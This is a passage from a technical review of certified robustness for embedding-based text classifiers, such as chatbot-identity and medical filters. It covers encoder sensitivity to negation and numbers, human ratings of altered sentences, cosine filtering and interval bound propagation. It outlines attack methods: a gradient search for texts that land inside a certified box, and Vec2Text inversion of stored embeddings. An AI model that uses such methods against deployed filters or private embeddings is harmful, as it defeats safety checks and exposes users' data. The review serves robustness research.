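The median gap with text-embedding-3-large was 0.39, and the squared distance to the nearest change of meaning can't be smaller than the gap. So for half the paragraphs, even the nearest change of meaning had a cosine of about 0.8 or less with the original. That is a very large drop if the edit only negated one statement or changed one date in a whole paragraph. By contrast, when Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, embedded a 13-word sentence with the numbers from 1 to 1000 in turn, the cosine between neighbouring versions was close to 1. Perhaps GPT-5 rewrote much more of each paragraph than the edit required. If so, the result is weak evidence that encoders notice small changes in long texts.

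### Negation and shared words

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. A naive test of negation that compares reversals with restatements therefore mixes the effect of changing the meaning with the effect of changing the wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two effects while auditing software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

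In the naive comparison, which did not control for word overlap, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts) and paraphrases about 6%. Paraphrases moved the vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as much as reversals in all 180 comparisons, across nine encoder configurations and 20 original sentences. Frias then built a set of reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, and there reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the reversal in 79% to 90% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

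So the claim that sentence encoders cannot represent negation is too strong. The evidence is limited to ten pairs per cell, one annotator, and short software and clinical instructions, but the contrast between the two comparisons is large.

For a ball or a cube, though, the relevant comparison is the naive one, which doesn't control for word overlap. The region has to contain paraphrases whether or not they share words with the original, and it has to exclude sentences that reverse the meaning while keeping nearly all the words. Matching pairs for overlap shows that the embedding reflects meaning, but paraphrases with few words in common, such as "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?", are still just as far apart.

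Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used a larger set of sentence pairs, which people had already rated for similarity, and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Across the encoders, which included gte, bge, e5 and mxbai, the more highly rated pairs gave these results:

| Human rating of the pair (0 to 1) | Negated version closer than the other sentence |
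|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 | about 23% |

These figures are much better than those from Frias's naive comparison, probably because highly rated pairs in this dataset often share many words, whereas Frias's restatements shared almost none. Cao illustrates the problem with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", for which one gte encoder gave a cosine of 0.82 with a paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation. For pairs rated this highly, though, the paraphrase usually scores higher than the negation.

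*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also compared negation with changes that preserve meaning, and found that only some models separated the two.

### Swapped roles

"A sued B" and "B sued A" contain the same words, so an encoder can distinguish them only if it represents who did what. That difference could determine which class a sentence belongs to in the medical filter. "My dog bit me" is about a person's injury, while "I bit my dog" is about a dog's, which is presumably a matter for a vet.

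In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) generated such pairs automatically. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of its participants and actions, swaps two nodes, and turns the graph back into text, so that "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Other edits negate a statement, replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, or drop a detail. A separate model then discarded any result that did not clearly contradict the original. Two people checked 200 of the remaining sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

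They tested 29 encoders, most of them small, on whether a real paraphrase was closer to the original than the altered sentence was. On average, the encoders failed this often:

| Edit | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Opposite word | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| Dropped detail | 10.3% |
| More general word | 8.7% |

Encoders also do worse when paraphrases share fewer words. Li and colleagues tested them on paraphrases from two datasets, one with very similar wording and one in which ChatGPT had varied the wording more. Their score combines the share of correct comparisons with a measure of how well a single threshold separates the pairs. The score of all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a close relative of the small Sentence-BERT encoder that Casadio and colleagues used, fell from 0.92 on the first dataset to 0.56 on the second. The score of SGPT-125M,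 a much smaller version of Casadio and colleagues' Sentence-GPT encoders, fell from 0.75 to 0.40. Even the best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

Encoders built from large language models do seem to represent words' roles, such as subject and object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a model that rebuilds the vector of a simple sentence from codes for its words and their roles. During training, seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences that used these nouns in the roles missing from training, the rebuilt vectors still accounted for 93.5% of the variation in the vectors of the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

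That does not show how far apart the encoder places "A sued B" and "B sued A". Most of the variation could come from the words and only a little from the roles. No published test seems to report this distance for encoders of that size.

### Changed numbers

Changing "2 tablets" to "20 tablets" can make a medical query far more urgent. Deng and colleagues tested how encoders handle numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the encoder should place the question closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%.

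Averaged over 13 encoders, the correct answer was closer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models reached 56% and older ones 51%. The results varied with number format. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8, but no encoder exceeded 54% on the original set of whole numbers up to 999.

An encoder could place the 20% and 5% sentences far apart and still fail this task, because it must also place the right one closer to the question. The experiment with neighbouring numbers is closer to what a region requires, and in it the vectors barely changed.

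The number may nevertheless be present in the vector. Deng and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the number from the embedded answer, and concluded that older encoders made this easier than those built from large language models. They measured the fit with adjusted $R^2$, which should never exceed 1, yet every value in their table does, and one is 4.98. The formula is

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n - 1}{n - p - 1},$$

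where n is the number of test sentences and p is the number of coordinates. If p is larger than n, the fraction is negative and worse predictions get higher scores. Assuming 300 test sentences, which fits their description, we can solve for the ordinary $R^2$. It comes to roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the encoders built from large language models. For the older ones it ranges from about −0.5, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.8. This reverses their conclusion, and it suggests that the larger encoders record the number even though it hardly affects the distance.

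### Information that distance hides

An encoder can record a difference in meaning along a few directions while other differences account for most of the distance between two embeddings. A classifier can still detect the difference in meaning because it learns which directions matter, whereas a ball or a cube treats all directions alike.

Cao's remedy uses the same fact. It finds the coordinates in which paraphrases resemble the original more than negated sentences do, and gives those coordinates more weight when computing similarity. Cao reports significant improvements without retraining the encoder, including for encoders built from large language models. Giving a coordinate more weight has the same effect as narrowing a box in that coordinate, so a developer could probably use similar measurements to shape certified regions.

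The reduction to 30 dimensions could undo this, because a difference that contributes little to distance is likely to lie mostly in the directions it discards. Nobody seems to have measured how much information about negation, roles or numbers remains after this step in Casadio and colleagues' pipeline.

### Whether newer encoders do better

Newer encoders do somewhat better in the tests that include them, but the improvements are far from solving the problem. Encoders built from large language models were five percentage points ahead on numbers. The share of short questions with a positive gap was ten percentage points higher for text-embedding-3-large than for all-mpnet-base-v2.

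An encoder's size and benchmark ranking are poor guides to how well it handles edited text. In October 2024, cde-small-v1 was the best small encoder on the widely used MTEB benchmark, but it ranked about two thirds of the way down the list of 29 in *Sentence Smith*. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in existing benchmarks. Average scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets, and some smaller encoders performed well enough on the paraphrased texts that large ones seem unnecessary for handling paraphrases. A developer is better off testing an encoder on the edits that matter for the task.

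### From a high cosine to a place inside the region

A high cosine can be alarming without putting a sentence inside a certified region. One of Frias's examples changes "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about a study drug, and the two versions have a cosine of 0.9608. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9608} = 0.28.$$

The corners of a 30-dimensional cube with ε = 0.05 are 0.27 from its centre. If the reduction to 30 dimensions preserved the whole distance, the reversed instruction would lie just outside a cube of this size around the original, but the reversed instruction could lie inside if the reduction removed part of the difference.

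In the same audit, the closest edit that changed the meaning had a cosine of 0.9997 with the original, or a distance of about 0.024. Because this distance is less than ε, no coordinate can differ by more than ε, whichever way the axes point and however many dimensions the reduction removes. The edited sentence would therefore be inside the cube.

Even then, no verifier could certify the cube if the two sentences belonged to different classes and the classifier got both right. Closeness in the encoder therefore shows only that a region could include a wrong meaning. To show that it does, someone has to embed the wrong sentence, apply the same rotation and reduction, and check each coordinate against the limits of a box that a verifier has certified. The tests of negation, roles and numbers only compare similarities. Casadio and colleagues did perform this check for embedding error, but with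 altered training sentences instead of edits chosen to be difficult.

### Semantic collisions

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) takes a more direct approach by constructing semantic collisions, which are texts unrelated to a given input that a model judges equivalent to it. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, a text that resembles the input but gets a different output. The method uses gradients to search for collisions, and it succeeded against models for identifying paraphrases, retrieving documents, suggesting replies and summarising texts.

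Those experiments targeted judgements of similarity, but the idea carries over to a certified box. If the box runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$ in coordinate j, a search could try to minimise

$$\sum_j \max\big(0,\; l_j - E(t)_j,\; E(t)_j - u_j\big)$$

over texts t. The sum measures how far E(t) lies outside the box, and it is zero exactly when E(t) is inside. The search would not need to consult the classifier, because the certificate already guarantees the class of every point in the box. Any text from another class that brought the sum to zero would be a proven error.

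This would also avoid a weakness in the existing measurements of embedding error, which depend on negative sentences that the classifier had learned to reject. However, a search guided by gradients may produce strings that no ordinary user would type. These strings matter a great deal for a system that certifies regions of safe messages, because an attacker would be willing to type them, but they hardly matter for a chatbot that discloses its identity.

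### Turning vectors back into text

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines embedding inversion as finding a model that takes the embedding E(x) of a text x and produces a text approximately equal to x. Researchers study it mainly as a threat to privacy, since many companies store embeddings of private documents. In certification, it can be used to search for sentences in parts of a region that nobody has thought to check.

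The standard method for recovering text from an embedding is Vec2Text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). One model guesses the text. The program embeds the guess, and a second model revises it using the difference between that embedding and the target. The last two steps repeat until the guess stops getting closer. In its best setting, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts.

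Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to three encoders, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category and at most five rounds of correction. The share of texts recovered exactly, apart from capitals and spacing at the ends, was:

| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
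| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |

The health-related texts may have been easier to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". The method recovered nearly half of them exactly, so the vectors often record the precise wording. This fits the evidence that encoders retain more information than the distances between their vectors indicate. Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure how often the method recovered names or numbers.

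The Vec2Text experiments inverted the vectors of real texts. A point picked from inside a certified box is harder to invert, because most such points are not the vector of any sentence, and Vec2Text would return some text whose vector is only fairly close. The point also has only 30 coordinates after dimension reduction, while the inversion model needs the encoder's full output, which is 384 numbers for the Sentence-BERT encoder in ANTONIO. The other 354 could be taken from the vector of the sentence at the centre of the box, or from those of various other sentences to get a wider range of guesses.

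None of this needs to work perfectly, because the developer can embed each guess and check whether it lies in the box. The certificate covers any guess that does, even if it doesn't match the point that prompted it, and a person can then judge whether it has the right meaning. Training takes the most work, since Vec2Text needs separate models for each encoder. For the three encoders in the table, training the second model took 28 to 48 hours on five graphics processors. A run that produced only paraphrases would be weaker evidence, because each attempt returns a single text and the same box may contain many others.

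## Whether people judge the test sentences to mean the same

A person has to judge whether a sentence belongs in a region, and this includes the test sentences. Generalisability is measured as if every altered sentence should fall inside the regions, and the semantic boxes are built as if every alteration were a version of the original. Both rely on the programs that alter sentences to preserve their meaning. When Casadio and colleagues asked people to check a sample, the annotators thought that most alterations kept the right label, but that a fifth or more of the rewritten questions about robots did not.

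### Ratings of 290 altered sentences

Two annotators rated the same 290 sentence pairs, each with an original sentence and an altered version. The sample had ten sentences for each type of character or word change, plus 50 Vicuna rewrites per dataset. The annotators scored how close the two sentences were in meaning, from 1 ("something completely different") to 4 ("exactly the same meaning"). They also scored the grammar from 1 to 3 and said whether the positive label was correct for the altered sentence, with "unsure" as a third option.

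In the table, each cell gives the first annotator's result and then the second's:

| Altered sentences | Pairs | Meaning scored 3 or 4 | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, character and word changes | 110 | 86%, 84% | 88%, 85% | 1%, 5% |
| Robot questions, Vicuna | 50 | 74%, 76% | 78%, 70% | 20%, 24% |
| Medical, character and word changes | 80 | 96%, 80% | 90%, 98% | 0%, 0% |
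| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 74%, 70% | 88%, 74% | 4%, 0% |

Vicuna did worst on the questions about robots, where one annotator rejected the label of 10 of the 50 rewrites and the other rejected 12. With only 50 rewrites, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. On the medical set, Vicuna changed the meaning about as often but seldom changed the label, because a medical question rewritten as a different medical question keeps its label.

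The annotators often disagreed about individual sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For meaning, its 95% confidence interval was 0.56 to 0.69, which they call moderate. The correlation was 0.43 for grammar, partly because only one annotator counted misspellings as bad grammar, and 0.29 for labels.

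The figure for labels probably overstates the disagreement. The calculation uses 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "unsure", so it treats "unsure" as further from "yes" than "no" is. Also, most answers were "yes", and this kind of coefficient tends to be low when the answers hardly vary.

One of the examples is also doubtful. Both annotators scored the question about computers and emotions as close in meaning to its altered version but inconsistent in label. The same question also appeared among the negative sentences in certified boxes. If the original was negative, an annotator who said the *positive* label was wrong was agreeing with the dataset, and the label had not changed.

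### Edits that change the meaning by design

Some of the alterations were unlikely to preserve the meaning. One of the six word rules for R-U-A-Robot adds a negation and another changes the tense, so "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" becomes "if you are not a chatbot" or "if you were a chatbot". Each word rule produced 2,890 of the 44,013 altered questions about identity in the mixed set of character, word and Vicuna alterations, so these two rules together account for 13% of them.

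A direct question is still about identity after negation, but the rule is harder to defend for sentences that contain a statement. R-U-A-Robot includes "I'm a man, what about you?", and negating the first half reverses the speaker's claim and makes it less clear what the question is about. Changing the tense is doubtful even for direct questions. Whether you *were* a chatbot is a different question from whether you are one, although disclosure would still be a sensible reply.

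The ratings do not show how serious this is, because Casadio and colleagues report all the character and word changes together. The annotators gave 15 and 18 of the 110 altered robot questions a score of 1 or 2 for meaning. The sample included ten negations and ten changes of tense, which could account for all the low scores or few of them.

Polyjuice raises a similar objection, and nobody rated its output. Casadio and colleagues describe it as a "general-purpose counterfactual generator". Such a generator makes small edits to a sentence to show how a model responds, and the edits often change the meaning. Yet the Polyjuice boxes gave the best results of the main experiments on the medical set. Most rewrites may well have kept the label, since the class covers every medical subject. The boxes are then evidence about robustness within a class, but whether they are also evidence about robustness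 to paraphrase is an open question.

### Filtering by cosine similarity

People cannot rate tens of thousands of sentences, so Casadio and colleagues also tried two automatic checks. The first is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered sentence,

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}.$$

They discarded every alteration that scored 0.6 or less, then redrew the boxes and retrained the classifiers. For the positive class, the filter kept these shares:

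| Dataset and encoder | Character changes | Word changes | Vicuna rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, Sentence-BERT | 87.84% | 99.24% | 67.00% |
| Robot questions, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 98.05% | 98.69% | 82.01% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT | 96.12% | 99.56% | 92.07% |
| Medical, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 99.29% | 99.71% | 92.65% |

With Sentence-BERT, the filter discarded 1,757 misspelt questions about robots but only 131 of the 17,340 word changes. Even if all 131 were negations, it kept more than 95% of the negated sentences. People can easily read "Are you a robt?", so the filter is stricter about harmless edits than about edits that reverse a statement's meaning. This is expected, since adding "not" barely changes the embeddings these encoders produce. The reversed drug instruction in Frias's audit, with a cosine of 0.96, would have passed the filter easily.

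The share of rewrites that the filter discarded does not match the human ratings either. The filter discarded 8% of the medical Vicuna rewrites, while the annotators gave 26% and 30% of their sample a meaning score of 1 or 2. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they could not tell whether the filter removes the sentences that differ in meaning. They could have checked quickly by computing the cosine for each of the 290 rated pairs.

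A more basic problem is that the same encoder produces both the filter's scores and the boxes. If it places a sentence with another meaning close to the original, that sentence passes the filter and helps to define the box, which is the error the filter should catch. If it places a good paraphrase far away, the filter discards the paraphrase, and the box no longer has to cover it. A second encoder would be a better judge, as would people. (To their credit, they counted coverage on the unfiltered test set, so discarding difficult paraphrases did not automatically raise the score.)

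One row of the results looks like a mistake. With all three encoders, the filter kept about 99% of word changes to positive robot sentences and to medical sentences of both classes, but only 12.5% of word changes to negative robot sentences. That last set has 17,309 sentences, 31 short of six per original. If the program compared two lists line by line, a few missing lines would have paired most alterations with the wrong original. This is a guess, but it fits with the other sets of word changes having no missing lines. The embedding error results used the unfiltered negatives, so they are not affected.

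Filtering raised the share of certified boxes for Sentence-BERT with PGD training from 15.92% to 21.89% on R-U-A-Robot and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical set. However, removing points from a box can only shrink it, and smaller boxes are easier to certify whether or not the removed sentences were bad paraphrases. The classifier's precision on altered robot questions hardly changed, rising from 81.25% to 82.89%.

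On R-U-A-Robot, the number of boxes containing a known negative sentence rose from one to three after filtering. The highest embedding error, 0.09%, therefore belongs to the filtered boxes, 21.89% of which were certified. About one certified box in 250 contained a known negative. The earlier estimate of one in 180 was too high because it used the certification rate for unfiltered boxes.

### Counting shared words with ROUGE-N

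The second check is ROUGE-N, which counts the sequences of N words that two sentences share. Precision is the share of the altered sentence's sequences that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the altered sentence. If "Are you a robot?" is altered to "Are you really a robot?", four of the altered sentence's five words occur in the original, and all four of the original's words occur in the altered sentence, so ROUGE-1 precision is 0.8 and recall is 1. For ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of consecutive words, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3.

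"Are you building a robot?" gets the same four scores, although it means something different. ROUGE-N measures how much the wording has changed, not whether the meaning has. Casadio and colleagues recognise this, and they report the scores without setting a threshold or discarding any sentence. *Elephant in the Room*, a 2020 evaluation of adversarial text, gives some support for that caution. It found that embedding-based scores generally agreed with human ratings of preserved meaning, while BLEU, another count of shared word sequences, was less reliable.

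The Vicuna rewrites of robot questions that remained after filtering with Sentence-BERT had a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.568 and a ROUGE-3 precision of 0.208. They shared many single words with the originals but few three-word sequences, as one would expect from rewording.

The scores before filtering are hard to believe. Casadio and colleagues report that average ROUGE-1 recall for the medical rewrites was 0.230 before filtering and 0.553 after it. But the filter kept 92% of those rewrites, so the average before filtering must have been at least 0.51, even if every discarded rewrite scored zero. Unless the two figures are averages of different kinds, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison therefore provides little support for the paper's suggestion that the filter removes rewrites with invented content.

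The examples of bad rewrites are more informative than the scores. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" It took "Where did my period go??" literally and produced a request for help finding it. When asked to rephrase a question about headaches from not eating enough, it added that low blood sugar was the cause. All of these rewrites might still count as medical.

### Earlier studies of adversarial word changes

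Researchers had run into this problem several years earlier in work on adversarial attacks, which are programs that replace words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. An attack is interesting only if the correct answer stays the same, and the developers usually claimed that the meaning did too.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate their agreement that altered sentences kept their original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for the attack TextFooler and 2.70 for the attack GeneticAttack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

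People's judgments depend heavily on how the question is worded. Earlier studies had often asked whether two texts were "similar", and Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two texts similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They then looked for thresholds at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and arrived at a minimum cosine of 0.98 for the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. With this and other stricter limits, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. A minimum of 0.6 looks very lenient beside 0.98, although cosines from different encoders are not directly comparable.

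Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied single substitutions. Crowd workers saw 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. The last column gives the share with an average score above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree":

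| Attack | Minimum sentence cosine | Judged to preserve the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence filter and the worst ratings. It picks words that a language model predicts would fit the gap, and "good" and "bad" often fit the same gap. TextFooler also requires the original word and its replacement to be close in a space built to keep opposites apart, which seems to help more than the sentence filter. The sentence filter does have some value, since Hauser and colleagues found that substitutions with a higher sentence cosine were more likely to satisfy the raters. But *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) concluded that cosine filters on words or sentences do not reliably exclude invalid substitutions.

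Most attacks change several words, and the text keeps its meaning only if every change is acceptable. If 24% of substitutions are acceptable and they are independent, the chance that all three substitutions in a text are acceptable is $0.24^3$, or 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

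Other studies got much more favourable results, mostly by asking about the label. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples chosen because the model was vulnerable on them. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people classified altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. These results are compatible with the low scores for meaning, because a long review can remain obviously favourable even when substitutions change the meaning of several words.

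The percentages do not carry over to the chatbot filter. An attack keeps searching until the classifier fails, which favours substitutions that change the meaning, whereas Casadio and colleagues altered sentences without using the classifier. They also left out synonym substitution. Substitutions written by people might not be much better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found that human-written substitutions were no more natural or faithful to the sentiment than those of the best algorithms.

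### Newer generators and language models as raters

Language models have improved a great deal since Vicuna, and recent paraphrases get better ratings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase test questions for language models. Three AI experts scored the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. Paraphrasing test questions is different from rewriting a misspelt Reddit post, but a developer who drew the boxes today would probably start with far fewer bad rewrites.

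Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main judge of questions altered by misspellings, dropped words, and split or merged words. It marked 5 of 2,400 altered questions (0.2%) as having lost information needed for the answer. Their criterion is that the correct answer stays the same, which is closer to preserving a label than preserving meaning.

Three experts also judged 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and alteration, and GPT-5's answers matched theirs 94% of the time. This high agreement can still hide changes in meaning, because GPT-5 almost always answered "preserved" and so could disagree with the experts almost only where they answered "altered". If GPT-5 answered "altered" as rarely on the shared examples as on the rest, the experts must have judged about 6% of the shared examples altered, roughly thirty times GPT-5's own rate.

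*perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering text without changing its meaning, used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the meaning of 313 pairs directly. The mean rate of "same meaning" judgments was 0.67 for alterations that should preserve meaning and 0.15 for those that should not. The judge can evidently tell the two groups apart. However, no human ratings accompany the figures, so the first rate could fall short of 1 because some alterations were bad or because the judge was too strict.

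*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace human raters. The model must agree with a group of people at least as well as a person left out of the group does. Nobody seems to have applied the test to the alterations used in certification, and two annotators would be too few for it. If a model replaces human raters without this test, it may approve the sentences that are easy for models, as the title of *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) suggests for tests of grammar.

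### What wrong test sentences do to generalisability

Suppose a test set has 1,000 altered questions about identity, but the alterations have turned 200 of them into questions about something else. Compare two systems:

| | Real identity questions inside (of 800) | Other questions inside (of 200) | Reported generalisability | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 300 | 100 | 40% | 37.5% |
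| System B | 350 | 0 | 35% | 43.75% |

System B covers more of the right sentences than System A and none of the wrong ones, yet its generalisability is lower because each of the 100 wrong sentences inside A's regions counts as a success. If those regions are certified, each of these wrong sentences is also a proven false alarm.

In general, let q be the share of wrong sentences in the test set, a the share of right sentences that fall inside the regions, and b the share of wrong ones that do. Then

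$$G = (1 - q)\,a + q\,b.$$

The operator wants a high a and a low b, but G rises with both.

The human ratings allow a rough estimate of q, the share of wrongly labelled sentences, for the mixed set of robot questions, which has 31,790 character and word changes and 12,223 Vicuna rewrites. Excluding "unsure" answers, the rates at which the first annotator judged labels wrong imply about 2,700 wrongly labelled sentences in this set, and the second annotator's rates imply about 4,400, so q is between 6% and 10%. After PGD training and without the cosine filter, the certified boxes contained 19% of the set. If q is 10%, the real coverage a could be from 10% to 21%, depending on how many of the wrongly labelled sentences are inside the boxes.

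If sentences that do not ask about identity are as likely as the others to lie in certified boxes, they make up between 520 and 830 of the 8,361 sentences inside. Casadio and colleagues found 72 altered negative sentences in the same boxes, but embedding error does not count bad rewrites of positive sentences.

The true number may be lower, because some wrong sentences will have prevented their boxes from being certified, though PGD training makes this less likely. People could measure the share of wrong sentences by rating a random sample of the 8,361. If the share is about 8%, 300 ratings would estimate it to within roughly three percentage points.

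## Certificates built on words, lists of sentences and directions of meaning

A robustness certificate for a text classifier can cover combinations of words, an explicit list of sentences, or a path along which one attribute gradually changes, instead of a region around a whole-sentence vector. Some of these certificates apply directly to texts, so there is no doubt about whether they cover any. But they cover fewer kinds of rewording, and someone still has to decide which sentences mean the same thing.

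### Intervals over allowed substitutes

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) both give each word a list of allowed substitutes and try to prove that no permitted combination changes the classifier's answer. Both use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it under every permitted combination.

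Suppose each word's vector is a single number and the text is "great event". "Great" is at 0.8, with the substitutes "good" at 0.6 and "fantastic" at 1.0. "Event" is at 0, with "occasion" at −0.1 and "conference" at 0.1. This gives nine phrases. The first number, $x_1$, lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the second, $x_2$, between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the network have two hidden units and one score:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 + 0.1.$$

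Adding the ends of the ranges puts $h_1$ between 0.5 and 1.1, and $h_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the program can establish that it is positive for all nine phrases without trying them one by one.

The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is lower because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they varied independently, and ERAN loses precision in much the same way. The bound gets looser with each layer. Jia and colleagues get much tighter bounds by training the network to minimise the upper bound on its worst-case loss.

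Huang and colleagues also limit the number of words that may change. If a text has 20 words with one substitute each, it can be described by 20 coordinates, each 0 for the original word and 1 for the substitute. A box around all the substitutes includes about a million texts, among them the one in which all 20 words have changed. Only 1,351 of these texts have at most three changes. Huang and colleagues use a simplex, a triangle extended to many dimensions. With a limit of three changes, it contains every point whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to at most 3, so it excludes any text with four or more changes. Its volume is about a billionth of the box's, but it still contains points that are not texts, such as the one where one coordinate is 3 and the rest are 0.

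They tested small convolutional networks on film reviews, allowing up to three changes. The last column gives the share of reviews that a network classified correctly in every permitted version, which they checked exhaustively:

| Change and training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Correct in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, ordinary training | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms, training on attacks | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
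| Synonyms, interval training | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Typos, ordinary training | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Typos, training on attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Typos, interval training | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The typo network trained on attacks looked nearly as robust as the interval-trained one until Huang and colleagues tried every version of each review. The attack had missed an error in about half of all the reviews, so an attack's failure to find an error does not certify that there is none.

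Jia and colleagues allowed substitutes for every word in a text. On longer film reviews from IMDB, their interval-trained models reached 75% accuracy against adversarially chosen substitutions. In the published version, ordinary training reached 12% and data augmentation reached 41%.

These proofs require no assumptions about where an encoder places a sentence, which is an advantage over a certificate for the small network N alone. The word vectors come from a fixed table, so a program can look up every allowed substitute and make sure that the region contains it. For the listed substitutions, the first containment condition therefore holds by construction, and the proof covers the complete classifier.

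The remaining mismatch is between the listed substitutions and the ways people actually reword sentences. If "robot" has the substitutes "bot", "machine" and "chatbot", a proof for "Are you a robot?" covers "Are you a machine?" but not "Am I talking to a machine?". Huang and colleagues say that paraphrasing is outside their specification. They take synonyms from an automatically built database and filter them by part of speech. One of the resulting substitutions changes "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution". The classifier then changes its answer and so counts as fragile, though few people would write the second phrase. Human raters rejected most of the single-word substitutions that attack programs proposed, so a longer list of substitutes is not necessarily better.

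Large encoders are also a problem for the method. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Huang and colleagues certified character-level networks with interval methods, although *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) states that these methods do not apply to models that read characters or pieces of words. The survey's claim is more plausible for word pieces, because a substitute word may split into a different number of pieces and shift everything after it.

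### Does interval training help with harder changes of wording?

Training a network to keep its predictions stable when its word vectors move slightly might also make it more robust to other rewording. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested this on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. For each setting, they trained 20 three-layer networks of about 40,000 parameters each on short film reviews. Interval training used cubes of half-width 0.001 or 0.01 around the word vectors, not lists of synonyms.

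The test sentences came from templates, such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good", and from an earlier collection of difficult sentences by Barnes and colleagues. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the templates, then on that collection:

| Test and network | Ordinary training | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 0.40, 0.63 | 0.39, 0.65 | 0.42, 0.61 |
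| Negation, convolutional | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.47, 0.43 |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 0.47, 0.70 | 0.29, 0.72 | 0.28, 0.71 |
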